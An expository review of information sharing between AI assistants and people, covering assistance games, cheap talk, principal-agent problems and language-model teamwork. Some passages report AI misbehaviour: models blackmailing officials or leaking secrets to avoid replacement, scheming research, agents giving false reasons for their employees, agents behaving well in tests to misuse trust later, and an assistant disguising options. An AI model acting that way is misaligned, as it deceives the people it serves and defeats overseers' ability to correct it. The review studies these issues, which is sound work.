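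Suppose an assistant tries to install a program on a remote computer and succeeds half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment that needs the program. The experiment earns 1 if the program is installed and −2 if not, and skipping it earns 0. Without an error log, she expects −0.5 from running the experiment, so she skips it. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, which earns 0.5 on average. The log is therefore worth 0.5, and an optimal assistant switches it on even though it may reveal the assistant's failure. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings. Earlier research found that such training can reward a model for hiding error messages.

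But they also prove that in some games every optimal joint policy has the assistant show the person less than it could, even though showing her more would take no extra effort.

### What counts as showing less

One signal is *less informative* than another if someone who has the second could produce the first from it without knowing the state, but not the other way round. Formally, let $P(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\hat P(\cdot\mid s)$ be the distributions of two signals in state $s$. Then $\hat P$ is at most as informative as $P$ if there is a function $F$, which may involve chance, such that for every state $s$

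$$X\sim P(\cdot\mid s)\;\Rightarrow\;F(X)\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s).$$

$\hat P$ is strictly less informative if no such function leads back from $\hat P$ to $P$. For example, suppose one weather forecast is right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, whatever the weather. Reversing the better forecast one time in eight makes it right 0.9 × ⅞ + 0.1 × ⅛ = 80 per cent of the time. Doing this doesn't require knowing the weather, so the second forecast is less informative. Some signals, such as a list of prices and a list of sizes, are not comparable.

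An assistant's action is *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and earned the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative observation. An assistant that leaves out a detail because it is doing something more useful is not interfering. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can account for what it hides and still form accurate probabilities about the world.

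### Hiding options to pass on a private fact

Their main example concerns CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics cards. A person asks her computer which of ten versions she can install. She sees which are available, while the assistant sees which are compatible with the rest of her software. The assistant can remove versions from the list before she reads it, and she then picks one. Both score 1 if her pick is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

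Suppose five versions are available and two are compatible. If she sees all five, she has a two-in-five chance of picking one that works. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, she sees only the two that work, and either choice succeeds. If all combinations with at least one working version are equally likely, she ends up with a working version 53 per cent of the time when the assistant hides nothing, and every time when it hides the incompatible versions. She needs no convention to interpret the list, because she can pick anything on it.

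The assistant has to interfere here only because it cannot speak. If it could say "install version 7", it could leave the list alone. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the person everything it observes without penalty, some optimal joint policy contains no interfering actions. Real messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can send text. Related work on off-switches has also found that better information or more communication does not always make an assistant defer more to a person.

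The need to interfere also disappears if the assistant has no private information. If the assistant hides something under an optimal joint policy, the team can do equally well when the assistant shows her the fuller observation, because she can apply the function $F$ herself and act as she would have before. To do this, she must know what the assistant would have hidden. In the CUDA example, that depends on which versions are compatible, which she does not know.

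### Judging the whole policy

The same point resolves the puzzle about free information. As a single action, removing version 3 from the list only takes information away. But under the policy "remove every incompatible version", the list depends on facts that the person could not otherwise observe. If she knows the policy, she can conclude that every version left on the list is compatible, which she could not conclude from the full list. No function of the full list alone could produce the filtered one, so the filtered list is not less informative.

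Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares whole policies and assumes that the person knows which one the assistant follows. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal joint policy without interference in this sense, again because she could discard any extra information. There might be an endless series of ever more informative policies, so they select an optimal policy that leaves her least uncertain about the state. Information that requires no trade-off therefore never hurts a team that plays optimally, as long as "information" includes what each agent can infer from the other's policy.

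The second definition also covers physical actions. If the assistant knows that a door is locked, it could try the handle in front of her, which would reveal this and change nothing else. The definition therefore counts not trying the handle as interference, although few people would say that the assistant had hidden anything.

### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere because it needs to learn from a person who picks whatever suits her best at the moment. Suppose she is about to run a job on one of two computers, and the assistant will later choose a computer for her. She strongly prefers machines built around either graphics cards or ordinary processors, and she slightly prefers one of two processor brands. Both of today's machines use ordinary processors, one of each brand. Getting her favourite brand today is worth 1, and getting her favourite type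 of machine later is worth 10. The assistant initially considers each preference equally likely.

| What happens today | Reward today | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| she sees the real machines and picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| the assistant makes one machine look like a graphics machine, and she picks her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| she sees the real machines and uses her pick as a code for her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
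| she says which type she prefers and picks her favourite brand | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The disguise can work even on a person who knows about it, because she does best to pick the type she prefers as long as some of the choices she sees are genuine. Unlike the filtered list, the disguise is interference under both definitions.

The code in the third row makes the disguise unnecessary, but she would have to follow a convention, such as "the first machine means graphics", regardless of which machine she prefers, and Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. Letting her send messages to the assistant is a better remedy. They prove that if both agents can message each other freely, there is an optimal joint policy in which she chooses naturally and the assistant never interferes. One question would be enough here, though questions become a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make.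 Someone who discovers the disguise may also stop trusting later menus, a likely drawback that the game leaves out. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

### Sparing a person who makes mistakes

Even when neither agent has private information, the assistant may do better by showing the person less information if she sometimes chooses badly. Suppose she must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary that identifies the better setting without giving the values. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

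In the model of human error from earlier sections, she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. At β = 1, she picks the better setting 99.9 per cent of the time if she knows it is worth 7, 73 per cent if she knows it is worth 1, and 98 per cent if she has read the summary. The average payoff is therefore ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.73 = 3.86 with the full page and 4 × 0.98 = 3.93 with the summary.

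| β (higher means fewer mistakes) | Full page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The person who makes the most mistakes does worse with the summary than with the full page. She gains a lot from knowing when 7 points are at stake, because she then chooses more carefully. Someone who rarely errs would have been careful enough anyway, and the full page only makes her careless when little is at stake. A person who never errs scores 4 with either, so there is no reason to interfere.

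The summary's advantage is small and depends on a model in which only the values of the options affect her mistakes. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that a long manual page is easier to misread, which is plausible, but their calculation does not include the page's length.

There is better evidence that people sometimes choose worse with more information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as what it would add if a person used it optimally, and notes that people may not. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, compared judgements people had made with and without a model's support. People sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones were right about 79 per cent of the time without the model's advice and 76 per cent with it. People naming objects in noisy images were right 77 per cent of the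 time alone and 85 per cent when the model gave them a short list of possible answers.

Giacchetta and colleagues then trained a program to estimate the probability that a person errs on each case $x$ without support, $r_0(x)$, and with it, $r_1(x)$. The program shows the support only where $r_0(x)-r_1(x)$ is positive. If there is a limit on how often it may show support, it does so only for the cases where this difference is largest. With a limit of 30 per cent, accuracy on the emails rose to about 81 per cent.

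Two further studies with 545 people compared this program with letting participants decide when to see the support. The program led to higher accuracy on images (80 against 77 per cent) but not on emails (82 against 83). People followed 96 per cent of the email advice they had requested but only 85 per cent of the email advice the program showed them. This may explain the difference between the tasks, although the studies could not establish the cause.

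### How much to hide

Hiding an option also prevents the person from using what only she knows about it. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product is worth the sum of two attributes, each a random number between 0 and 1. The person sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some or all of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, starting with those whose second attribute it expects to be lowest. The person then chooses from the rest using only the first attribute.

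Simple formulas give the average reward in the extreme cases. In the table, a careful person always picks the product with the highest attribute she can see, and a careless person picks at random.

| Products hidden | Careful person, assistant knows nothing | Careful person, assistant knows all five | Careless person, assistant knows all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
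| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

When the assistant hides four products, it has in effect made the choice. This is best for a careless person, but it wastes everything a careful person knows.

Simulations of cases between these extremes, with 30,000 runs per setting, showed the same pattern. When the assistant knew two of the second attributes, it did best by hiding four products from a person who chose almost at random, even though she had more information than it did. It did best by hiding fewer from a person who chose more carefully. When the assistant had no private information, each hidden product lowered the reward. The gain from hiding products grew with how much the assistant knew. These results come from a single game without human participants, in which the simulated person never considers why a product is missing.

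### Choosing which facts to reveal

An assistant that can speak still has to decide what to say, because it usually knows far more than the person needs. In *Helpful Information Sharing for Partially Informed Planning Agents*, Keren, Wies and Bernardini (2023) look for the smallest set of facts that guarantees a partner can reach its goal.

In their example, a robot has to cross a room in which some squares are on fire. It can infer from smoke that a neighbouring square is burning, but not which one. It enters a square only if it is certain it is safe, so it turns back whenever it senses smoke and eventually gives up. A helper who knows the room needs to reveal only that two particular squares are safe. Other facts would be redundant, because the robot can work them out on the way. But the helper would have to reveal more than two to guarantee the shortest route.

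Checking every set of facts takes too long in large problems, so Keren and colleagues turn the task into an ordinary planning problem for one agent. They replace each fact, such as "square A4 is safe", with the statements "the robot knows that A4 is safe" and "the robot knows that A4 is not safe". They then add an action for each fact the helper could reveal, and give each of these actions a greater weight than all the robot's other actions combined. The plan with the lowest total weight therefore reveals as few facts as possible, and any standard planner can search for it.

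In tests on seven kinds of problem, with at least 100 examples of each, the helper had to reveal an average of 1 to 2.1 facts for the partner to reach its goal. Guaranteeing an optimal plan sometimes took more, such as 4.2 facts instead of 1.8 in a delivery problem. The new method solved all the delivery problems, while a search through sets of facts solved about half within ten minutes. The new method did worse than the search on two grid problems, partly because it ran out of memory when there were many facts to choose from.

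The helper in this method knows its partner's goal and everything else the partner knows, so it can work out what information the partner is missing. An assistant usually can't, because the person has private information. This is less of a problem for an algorithm that highlights a few facts about each case, according to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026). If the person interprets the highlighting correctly, anything else she knows can only improve her decision. The worst case is then a person who knows nothing else, so an algorithm designed for her also gives the best guarantee for everyone. The guarantee does not cover people who misinterpret the highlighting.

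### When a message is worth its cost

An agent should send a message or ask a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. Suppose an assistant knows that a bridge is closed, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the woman driving is going to the station. A warning saves her 20 minutes if she is, and nothing if she is going to the clinic. Listening takes the equivalent of 1 minute, so the warning is worth 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 minutes. If the chance were only 4 per cent, the warning would be worth −0.2 minutes, and the assistant should stay silent. How well the assistant shares what it knows therefore depends on how much it knows about her goal.

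*Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) applies this calculation to teams of machines. The sender predicts what each teammate would do with and without the message and adds up the differences in expected reward. In a rescue task, "I am going to this survivor" has a high value if a teammate would otherwise go to the same one. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a similar rule to questions, with the same fixed penalty for each one, and describes properly modelling a person's mental effort as an open problem.

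A simpler rule is to send messages when the agents' beliefs differ enough. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) tested this rule with simulated predators that search a grid for prey. On a large grid, the predators succeeded in 42 per cent of runs with the best of four thresholds, compared with 31 per cent for agents that learned when to communicate by trial and error. On a small grid, the rule brought no improvement. The predators had individual rewards, so this is weak evidence about teams with a shared goal. A message may also be of no use even when beliefs differ. The driver and her assistant may disagree about the bridge, but this does not matter if she is going to the clinic.

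The timing of a question also matters. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study a robot that fetches tools for a worker without knowing which workstation she is walking to. The robot should ask only while her steps so far fit more than one workstation and its best next step depends on which one it is. If her path will reveal the answer by step 5 and the robot's routes separate at step 4, a question may help at steps 4 and 5. If the routes separate only at step 7, the robot never needs to ask.

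On average, a worker may reveal her goal well before the latest possible step. Suppose one workstation is four squares to her right and one up, and another is four to the right and three down. If she wants the first and picks a shortest path at random, the step up that reveals her goal comes at step 3 on average, though it may come as late as step 5. Macke and colleagues therefore use the expected time to decide whether a question is worth asking.

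In tests on 100 random layouts with 50 workstations, the method did about as well as simpler rules when the penalty for asking a question was the same however many workstations it mentioned. It did much better than those rules when each workstation mentioned added to the penalty, and it asked 23 per cent fewer questions as that addition rose from 0 to half a step. The method needed several hours of advance computation for each layout, and it assumed that the worker always took a shortest path and answered truthfully.

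### Talking through a maze

Gnomes at Night is a maze game in which each player sees different walls and only one sees the treasure. Players could not talk in the earlier study of the game. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) let players type messages to each other.

Their agent combines a language model, GPT-3.5, with a planner. GPT-3.5 gives each message from the person one of nine labels: a request for one of five moves (including staying put), an acceptance, a refusal, a question, or nothing. The planner simulates 100 games before each move. At first it assumes the person can move in any direction. When she refuses a request, it records a wall at that spot and stops making plans that go through it. If two moves look equally good, it picks the one she asked for. The agent also asks her to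 make particular moves and tells her when a wall prevents it from doing what she wants.

Chen, Fried and Topcu recruited 150 people online. Each played five rounds in a 9-by-9 maze with another person, with this agent, or with a version of it that could not send or receive messages. The person saw the treasure in three rounds and their partner saw it in the other two. In four of the five rounds, teams with the talking agent reached the treasure in fewer turns than teams with the silent one. The overall difference between the three types of team was statistically significant (F(2, 627) = 10.53, p < 0.01), as was the difference between the two agents (p < 0.05). The analysis appears to treat every round as independent even though each person played five, so it may overstate the certainty of the result.

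Pairs of people still cooperated more efficiently than mixed teams of a person and the talking agent. They also talked more evenly, with each person sending about 7 messages per round. In the mixed teams, the agent sent about 18 and the person about 9. The agent recorded some walls that did not exist, possibly because people made mistakes or the language model misread their messages.

In the round where talking did not help, a long wall on the person's side cut off every route to the treasure. Pairs of people did far better in that round than either kind of mixed team. The researchers suspect that the players needed to agree on a plan several moves long, but the agent's labels could express only the next move.

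## When the goal is shared only in part

The man carrying boxes into the flat can believe his friend because she gains nothing by sending him to the wrong room. Most of what earlier sections said about teaching rests on this argument. When both agents receive the same reward, an uninformed agent that learns the goal will choose what is best for both, so the informed agent can't gain by misleading it. The uninformed agent can therefore trust any signal it understands. Agents with a common interest may still need a convention to understand each other, and one may hide details that the other would misuse, but neither has a reason to deceive the other for its own benefit. If the rewards differ even slightly, the informed agent may gain by misleading the uninformed one, which can then no longer trust every signal it understands.

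### What a biased sender can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a sender conveys to a receiver when their rewards differ. Their model is the standard account of *cheap talk*, which means messages that take no effort to send, that nobody can check, and that affect the rewards only through what the receiver does.

Suppose a site manager knows how much gravel her site needs, as a fraction θ of a lorry-load, and head office decides how much to send, $y$. Every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Head office wants to send exactly what the site needs, while she wants a little more, to be safe. If $b$ is the extra amount she wants, their losses are

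$$L_{\text{office}}=(y-\theta)^2,\qquad L_{\text{manager}}=(y-\theta-b)^2.$$

If $b$ is 0, she can report the exact figure and head office can believe it. If $b$ is 0.1 and head office believes her, she will ask for 0.5 when the site needs 0.4. No exact report is stable, because once head office learns to subtract 0.1, she gains by adding 0.2, and so on.

A vaguer report can be. Suppose she says only whether the site needs less or more than some cut-off $t$. Head office then sends the average need in that range, which is $t/2$ or $(1+t)/2$. If the site needs exactly $t$, she must be indifferent between the two deliveries, so the amount she wants has to lie halfway between them:

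$$t+b=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{t}{2}+\tfrac{1+t}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\tfrac12-2b.$$

With $b$ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the deliveries are 0.15 and 0.65. If the site needs 0.25, she wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "below 0.3". If it needs 0.35, she wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she truthfully says "above 0.3".

She can't credibly be more precise than that. By the same reasoning about indifference, each range must be 4$b$ longer than the one below it. With $b$ = 0.1, three ranges would have lengths of ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. In general, as Garrido-Merchán sets out, $N$ ranges are possible only if $2bN(N-1)<1$.

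| $b$ | The most she can credibly say | Head office's average loss | Her average loss | Her loss if she had to report θ truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the exact figure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | which of three ranges, divided at 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | nothing | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |

When $b$ is above 0.25, she still cannot convey anything. The last two columns show that her freedom to exaggerate hurts her too. At $b$ = 0.1, she loses about four times as much as she would if she had to tell the truth. Garrido-Merchán lists three remedies: bring the rewards closer together, make messages costly, or let one side commit itself in advance. A better channel is not among them, because letting a manager send longer messages does not make her more believable.

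These limits describe agents that have fully adapted to each other. Real senders often reveal more. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) cite laboratory studies in which people revealed less as interests diverged, but often still more than the theory allows. They then gave the sender's role to eight language models, with biases of up to 0.12. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged 0.82 at the largest bias, where the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. This average excludes one model that often ignored the required format. The models typically announced the true figure plus their bias, so a receiver that had seen enough messages could subtract the bias and recover the true figure.

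Several of the models could work out the vaguer reports. When the prompt told them how many ranges the equilibrium has, those trained to reason at length often named a correct range, and the best did so in 84 to 99 per cent of messages. But vagueness would have increased their losses here, because the receiver already knew how to correct for the exaggeration. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether they would stay as open if vagueness benefited them.

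In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a sender that learns by trial and error and a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy. When the two had identical interests, every stable outcome in the main setting achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication. When the sender's interests were biased away from the receiver's, there was no stable outcome. In simulations with this bias, the sender used one message for all high states and kept inflating its reports of the lower ones, but the receiver adjusted to each change, and both earned more than in the best equilibrium.

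This extra information is useful only to a receiver who knows the bias. If head office wrongly thinks the manager wants exactly what it wants, it will send 0.1 too much every time. If it has no idea what she wants, it can't tell whether a large request reflects a large need or exaggeration.

### Employees, machines and goals acquired in training

In the principal–agent problem, the agent has desires of its own, and the principal lacks information about the agent. Economists distinguish two cases. *Adverse selection* involves hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer can't see. *Moral hazard* involves hidden action, as when an employer can't see how hard an employee works.

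*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine. In a version of this example, a good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds, but the miner would need $10 to make up for the extra effort. On a fixed wage he does not work hard, and the average find is worth $1,000. A bonus of $30 for a good find makes hard work just worthwhile, because it adds $10 to his expected pay. The owner earns $1,480 on average after paying the bonus. If the miner cared about the find as much as the owner does, he would need no bonus.

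Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this problem aside for machines. They attributed AI misalignment "entirely" to the information gap, provided that designers can program in a reward function once they know it.

Designers of trained systems reward behaviour rather than installing a goal, and the system ends up with whatever tendencies the training produces. Even a perfect reward function could therefore produce an assistant with a different goal. Telling that assistant more about what the person wants would not help, just as telling the miner exactly where to dig would not make him work harder. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models pursued goals nobody had explicitly given them. In one set of simulations, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

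A defender of the original claim can point out that it was conditional on the program planning with an explicit reward function, as the simulated cooks in the kitchen do, and that the assistance game describes the assistant designers should aim for. The evidence of independent goals is also limited. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) summarises research in which language models schemed when given a goal in the prompt or when goals conflicted, but rarely schemed unprompted.

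This defence is fair to the model, but it requires dropping the word "entirely". If the claim holds only for machines that have the intended objective, somebody has to check whether a given machine has it. Until then, the person can't be sure that the assistant's messages deserve the trust that identical payoffs would justify.

Rauba and colleagues extend the argument to teams of AI agents in which a supervisor divides up a task and combines the results. The supervisor doesn't see everything its agents have read, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. It can't read their intentions from their parameters, and the reasons they give may differ from the computation that produced their answers. A supervisor that checked every step would gain little by delegating. If the agents also have goals of their own, the team meets both conditions of the principal–agent problem.

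On this view, an agent that secretly works against its task is a case of moral hazard, and the economic remedies are monitoring and rewards tied to results. An agent that behaves well in testing so that it can misuse people's trust later is a case of adverse selection, which calls for tests that are harder for a misaligned agent to pass than for an aligned one.

Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that language models aren't the rational maximisers of economic theory. They answer that people aren't either, that the assumption is a useful simplification, and that developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective. They also respond to the objection that better technology will let a supervisor see everything, arguing that access to an agent's internal states would not make its intentions readable.

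A substitute for the miner's bonus is harder to identify. The bonus works because the miner wants money and the owner knows that. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a contract with a language model is ill-defined, and they leave its terms to future research. Developers, unlike mine owners, can retrain the agent. Monitoring and testing therefore carry over from economics more easily than pay does.

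### Finding out whether goals overlap

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether the others want any of the same things. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, distinguish three situations. There is *full overlap* if at least one teammate shares each of the agent's goals, *partial overlap* if this is true of some of its goals, and *no overlap* if it is true of none. The goals worth pursuing are

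$$G^*=G^{\text{self}}\cap\left(G^{\text{others}}\cup G^{\text{solo}}\right),$$

which are those that the agent wants and that either a teammate also wants or the agent can achieve alone. Suppose one picker wants apples and plums, another wants apples and oranges, and large fruit takes two people to pick. The first should pick large apples with the other picker and small plums by herself. She should leave the large plums, because nobody will help her with them.

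In one of their two test games, a corner of a grid is worth 1 to an agent that wants it, but only if both agents go there. The centre is worth 0.2 even if only one agent goes there. If an agent that wants the corner thinks its teammate will come with probability $p$, its expected reward from going there is $p$, so it should go whenever $p$ is above 0.2. It can err by waiting in a corner for a teammate who wants something else, or by settling for the centre when the teammate would have come.

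Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, first learns from recorded behaviour how to reach each goal and then learns by trial and error which goal to choose. In the corner game, when some goals overlapped, GRILL and the three comparison methods did about as well as a planner that knew everyone's goals. When no goals overlapped, they all did considerably worse, and a standard learning algorithm chose the right square less than 30 per cent of the time. In a harder fruit-picking game, GRILL earned more than the others and pursued worthwhile goals over 90 per cent of the time in all three situations. However, it too often picked fruit alone when a teammate would have helped, and it was slightly worse than the other methods on this measure.

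Agents in these games also displayed a noisy cue about what they wanted. Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested whether agents did better with an added component that predicts their teammate's actions. It raised the average reward by 5.5 per cent when the cue was clear, 95.2 per cent when it was very noisy, and 142.6 per cent when there was no cue. Watching what others do is therefore most useful when they don't announce their goals. However, agents never gave deliberately false cues and could not have gained by doing so. Each game also had only two agents, both of which could see the whole grid.

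In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) ask what an outsider needs to know to join a group whose members cooperate well even though each one's payoffs are private. They assume that, over a long game, each member does nearly as well as if it had always played the single action that turned out best. They also assume that any two members do nearly as well together as they would in some equilibrium, where no other equilibrium is better for both of them.

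Even under these assumptions, an outsider needs more information to succeed. The members may begin each game with a handshake, a coded series of moves by which they tell each other what they want. If an outsider gets the code wrong, its partner may switch to protecting itself and never reveal its payoffs. With two actions per player and a handshake of five rounds, there are 1,024 possible openings. In the worst case that Loftin and colleagues construct, an outsider that has seen half of them still fails about 48 per cent of the time. With ten rounds there are more than a million openings, and the outsider would need to have seen about 95 per cent of them to fail only 5 per cent of the time.

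Loftin and colleagues propose that the outsider imitate the members only long enough to reach a good way of playing, then commit to a strategy that makes continuing worthwhile for its partner. A sensible partner will go along with this or switch to something that suits it even better. The number of past games the outsider must study then grows exponentially with the length of the imitation, which can be much shorter than the whole game. But the records of those games must include what each player wanted, which is usually unknown when payoffs are private.

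### Several people and one assistant

An assistant that serves a household or a company learns from several informed agents, who may want different things. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) define the assistant's objective as a *social welfare function*, a rule that combines everyone's rewards into one number. Under this definition, a designer chooses the "shared goal", which may not be what any of the people want.

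Suppose three flatmates want the living room at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each one's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their preferred temperature. An assistant that minimises total discomfort sets the thermostat to the average, 21. An assistant that minimises the discomfort of the worst-off flatmate sets it to 21.5, halfway between the extremes.

The assistant also has to learn what the flatmates like. Suppose each flatmate sets the thermostat for one evening, and from then on the assistant uses the average of the three settings. If the others are honest, the flatmate who wants 25 degrees can get it by setting the thermostat to 37, since (18 + 20 + 37)/3 = 25. The one who wants 18 would then have to set it to −3. Each flatmate wants the assistant to learn something false about their preferences, which is why Fickinger and colleagues call the game "no longer fully cooperative".

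The same reasoning applies to assistants that learn from demonstrations by matching average features of behaviour. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that a person can compute the most effective misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect the assistant. Whether a person benefits from misleading the assistant depends on what the other person wants. In the first paper's grid experiment, a simulated person did best by being honest when the other person's preferences overlapped with hers, and by misleading the assistant when the other person wanted something she didn't care about.

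A cleverer rule doesn't remove the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that if people may have any preferences, a deterministic rule will sometimes give someone a reason to misrepresent theirs, unless it allows at most two outcomes or lets one person decide. A rule that involves chance can avoid this only by mixing rules of these two kinds. The thermostat is an exception, because everyone has one favourite temperature and dislikes others more the further they are from it. If the assistant used the middle setting, 20, the flatmate who wants 25 could not change it by setting 37. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences in real tasks are usually so simple.

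One proposal is for assistants to learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. The flatmate who sets the thermostat to 37 would then have to spend an evening at 37 degrees. If the assistant will control only one evening afterwards and she cares equally about both evenings, her best setting is 26.2, which brings the average to 21.4. If it will control thirty evenings, her best setting is 34.2. Demonstrations are therefore most reliable when they make up a large part of what the person will experience. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to misrepresent them falls from a third to a ninth when casting the vote has consequences that matter to the voter as much as the outcome does.

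Fickinger and colleagues contrast this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters trained it to post racist comments by sending it large numbers of extreme messages. They wrote these messages to influence the system, and they lost nothing by exaggerating.

Giving each person their own assistant doesn't settle the conflict either. Taraz and colleagues simulated a company in which four employees' personal AI agents decide together who does which task. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told colleagues in private messages that they want to avoid working with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents have seen these messages, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. Neither employee has told her agent to lie.

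Of 140 agents built on open-weight models, whose parameters are public, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. Most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither agent gave way. Strong instructions about confidentiality reduced the share of agents that revealed the real reason from 71 to 1 per cent. The scenario leaves few good options by design, so these figures don't show how often agents mislead each other in ordinary work. But the agents didn't need desires of their own to mislead each other, since each was trying to get what its employee wanted and the employees wanted incompatible things.

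## Language-model agents with unequal information

Unlike the robots and carpenters in earlier sections, agents built on language models share a language from the start, so an agent that has information its partner needs can state it. Yet pairs of these agents often fail at tasks that one agent with all the information can solve, even when they have the same goal and no reason to mislead each other.

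Noticing what a partner doesn't know, telling them, asking for missing information and checking that you have understood are separate skills, and a language model can be good at one and poor at another. Suppose a woman phones a friend who is unpacking in her new flat and tells him to put the lamp on the left of the living room. She is picturing the room from the door, but he is standing at the window. If she notices this, she can tell him to put the lamp by the radiator. If she doesn't, he can ask which side she means, or check by describing where he is about to put it.

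### Noticing what a partner does not know

*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,172 questions about simulated homes. In most of them, a model receives what one agent, the observer, saw while moving around, including glimpses of a partner, and must infer what the partner has seen or believes. For example, if the observer has seen four books and the partner only two of them, the model must infer which books the partner could mean when asking for "the book on the table".

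| Model | Average over 14 kinds of question | What has the partner seen? | What does the partner think the observer knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 41.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.8% | 60.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.2% | 35.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 26.4% | 27.6% |

The last column is based on only 29 questions. When the models kept a written summary of what each agent had seen, Gemini's average rose to 71.7 per cent, but GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly.

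Yin and colleagues then replaced the videos with a text record of where everything was and what each agent did. On 280 questions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 87.1 per cent. Many of its errors therefore came from misreading the scene, although the record was also more complete than the videos.

The record helped less when the partner should have been unsure. For example, a partner who sees someone move one of two identical cups, but can't tell which, doesn't know where a particular cup is. Even with the full record, GPT-6 Astra attributed a definite belief to the partner in nine of fourteen questions like this. On another kind of question it made the opposite mistake, answering "unsure" all 20 times although half of the questions had a definite answer.

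An agent may also need to notice that it cannot finish a task alone. In *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of household tasks with the same rooms and goals. In one task of each pair, some objects take two agents to lift. Both agents know the goal, but they can learn which objects need two agents only by trying to lift them. An agent that finds such an object has to tell its partner.

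On the simpler of two sets of tasks, four earlier methods completed 99 to 100 per cent of the ordinary versions in time, but only 43 to 84 per cent of the versions that needed two agents. Cai and colleagues' method completed 99.3 per cent of these two-agent versions. On the harder set, it completed 58 per cent of the two-agent versions, and the others completed 25 to 46 per cent. The method uses the language model mainly to rate how plausible it is that an object is in each place, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each extra point doubles the weight, so if the kitchen gets a 3 and the bathroom a 1, their weights are 8 and 2 and their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. A conventional search program then plans for both agents.

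All five methods used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The gap between methods also narrowed when the agents had more time, which suggests that some of the failed runs would have succeeded if they had been given longer.

### Telling a partner what it needs

An agent that can send messages of any length can send everything it knows instead of working out what its partner lacks. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2026), one agent had a row of shapes in the right order but without colours, and the other had the colour of each shape but in a shuffled order. With five shapes, GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles with or without feedback. GPT-4o solved 40 per cent without feedback and 63 per cent when it learned which of its own answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B solved none.

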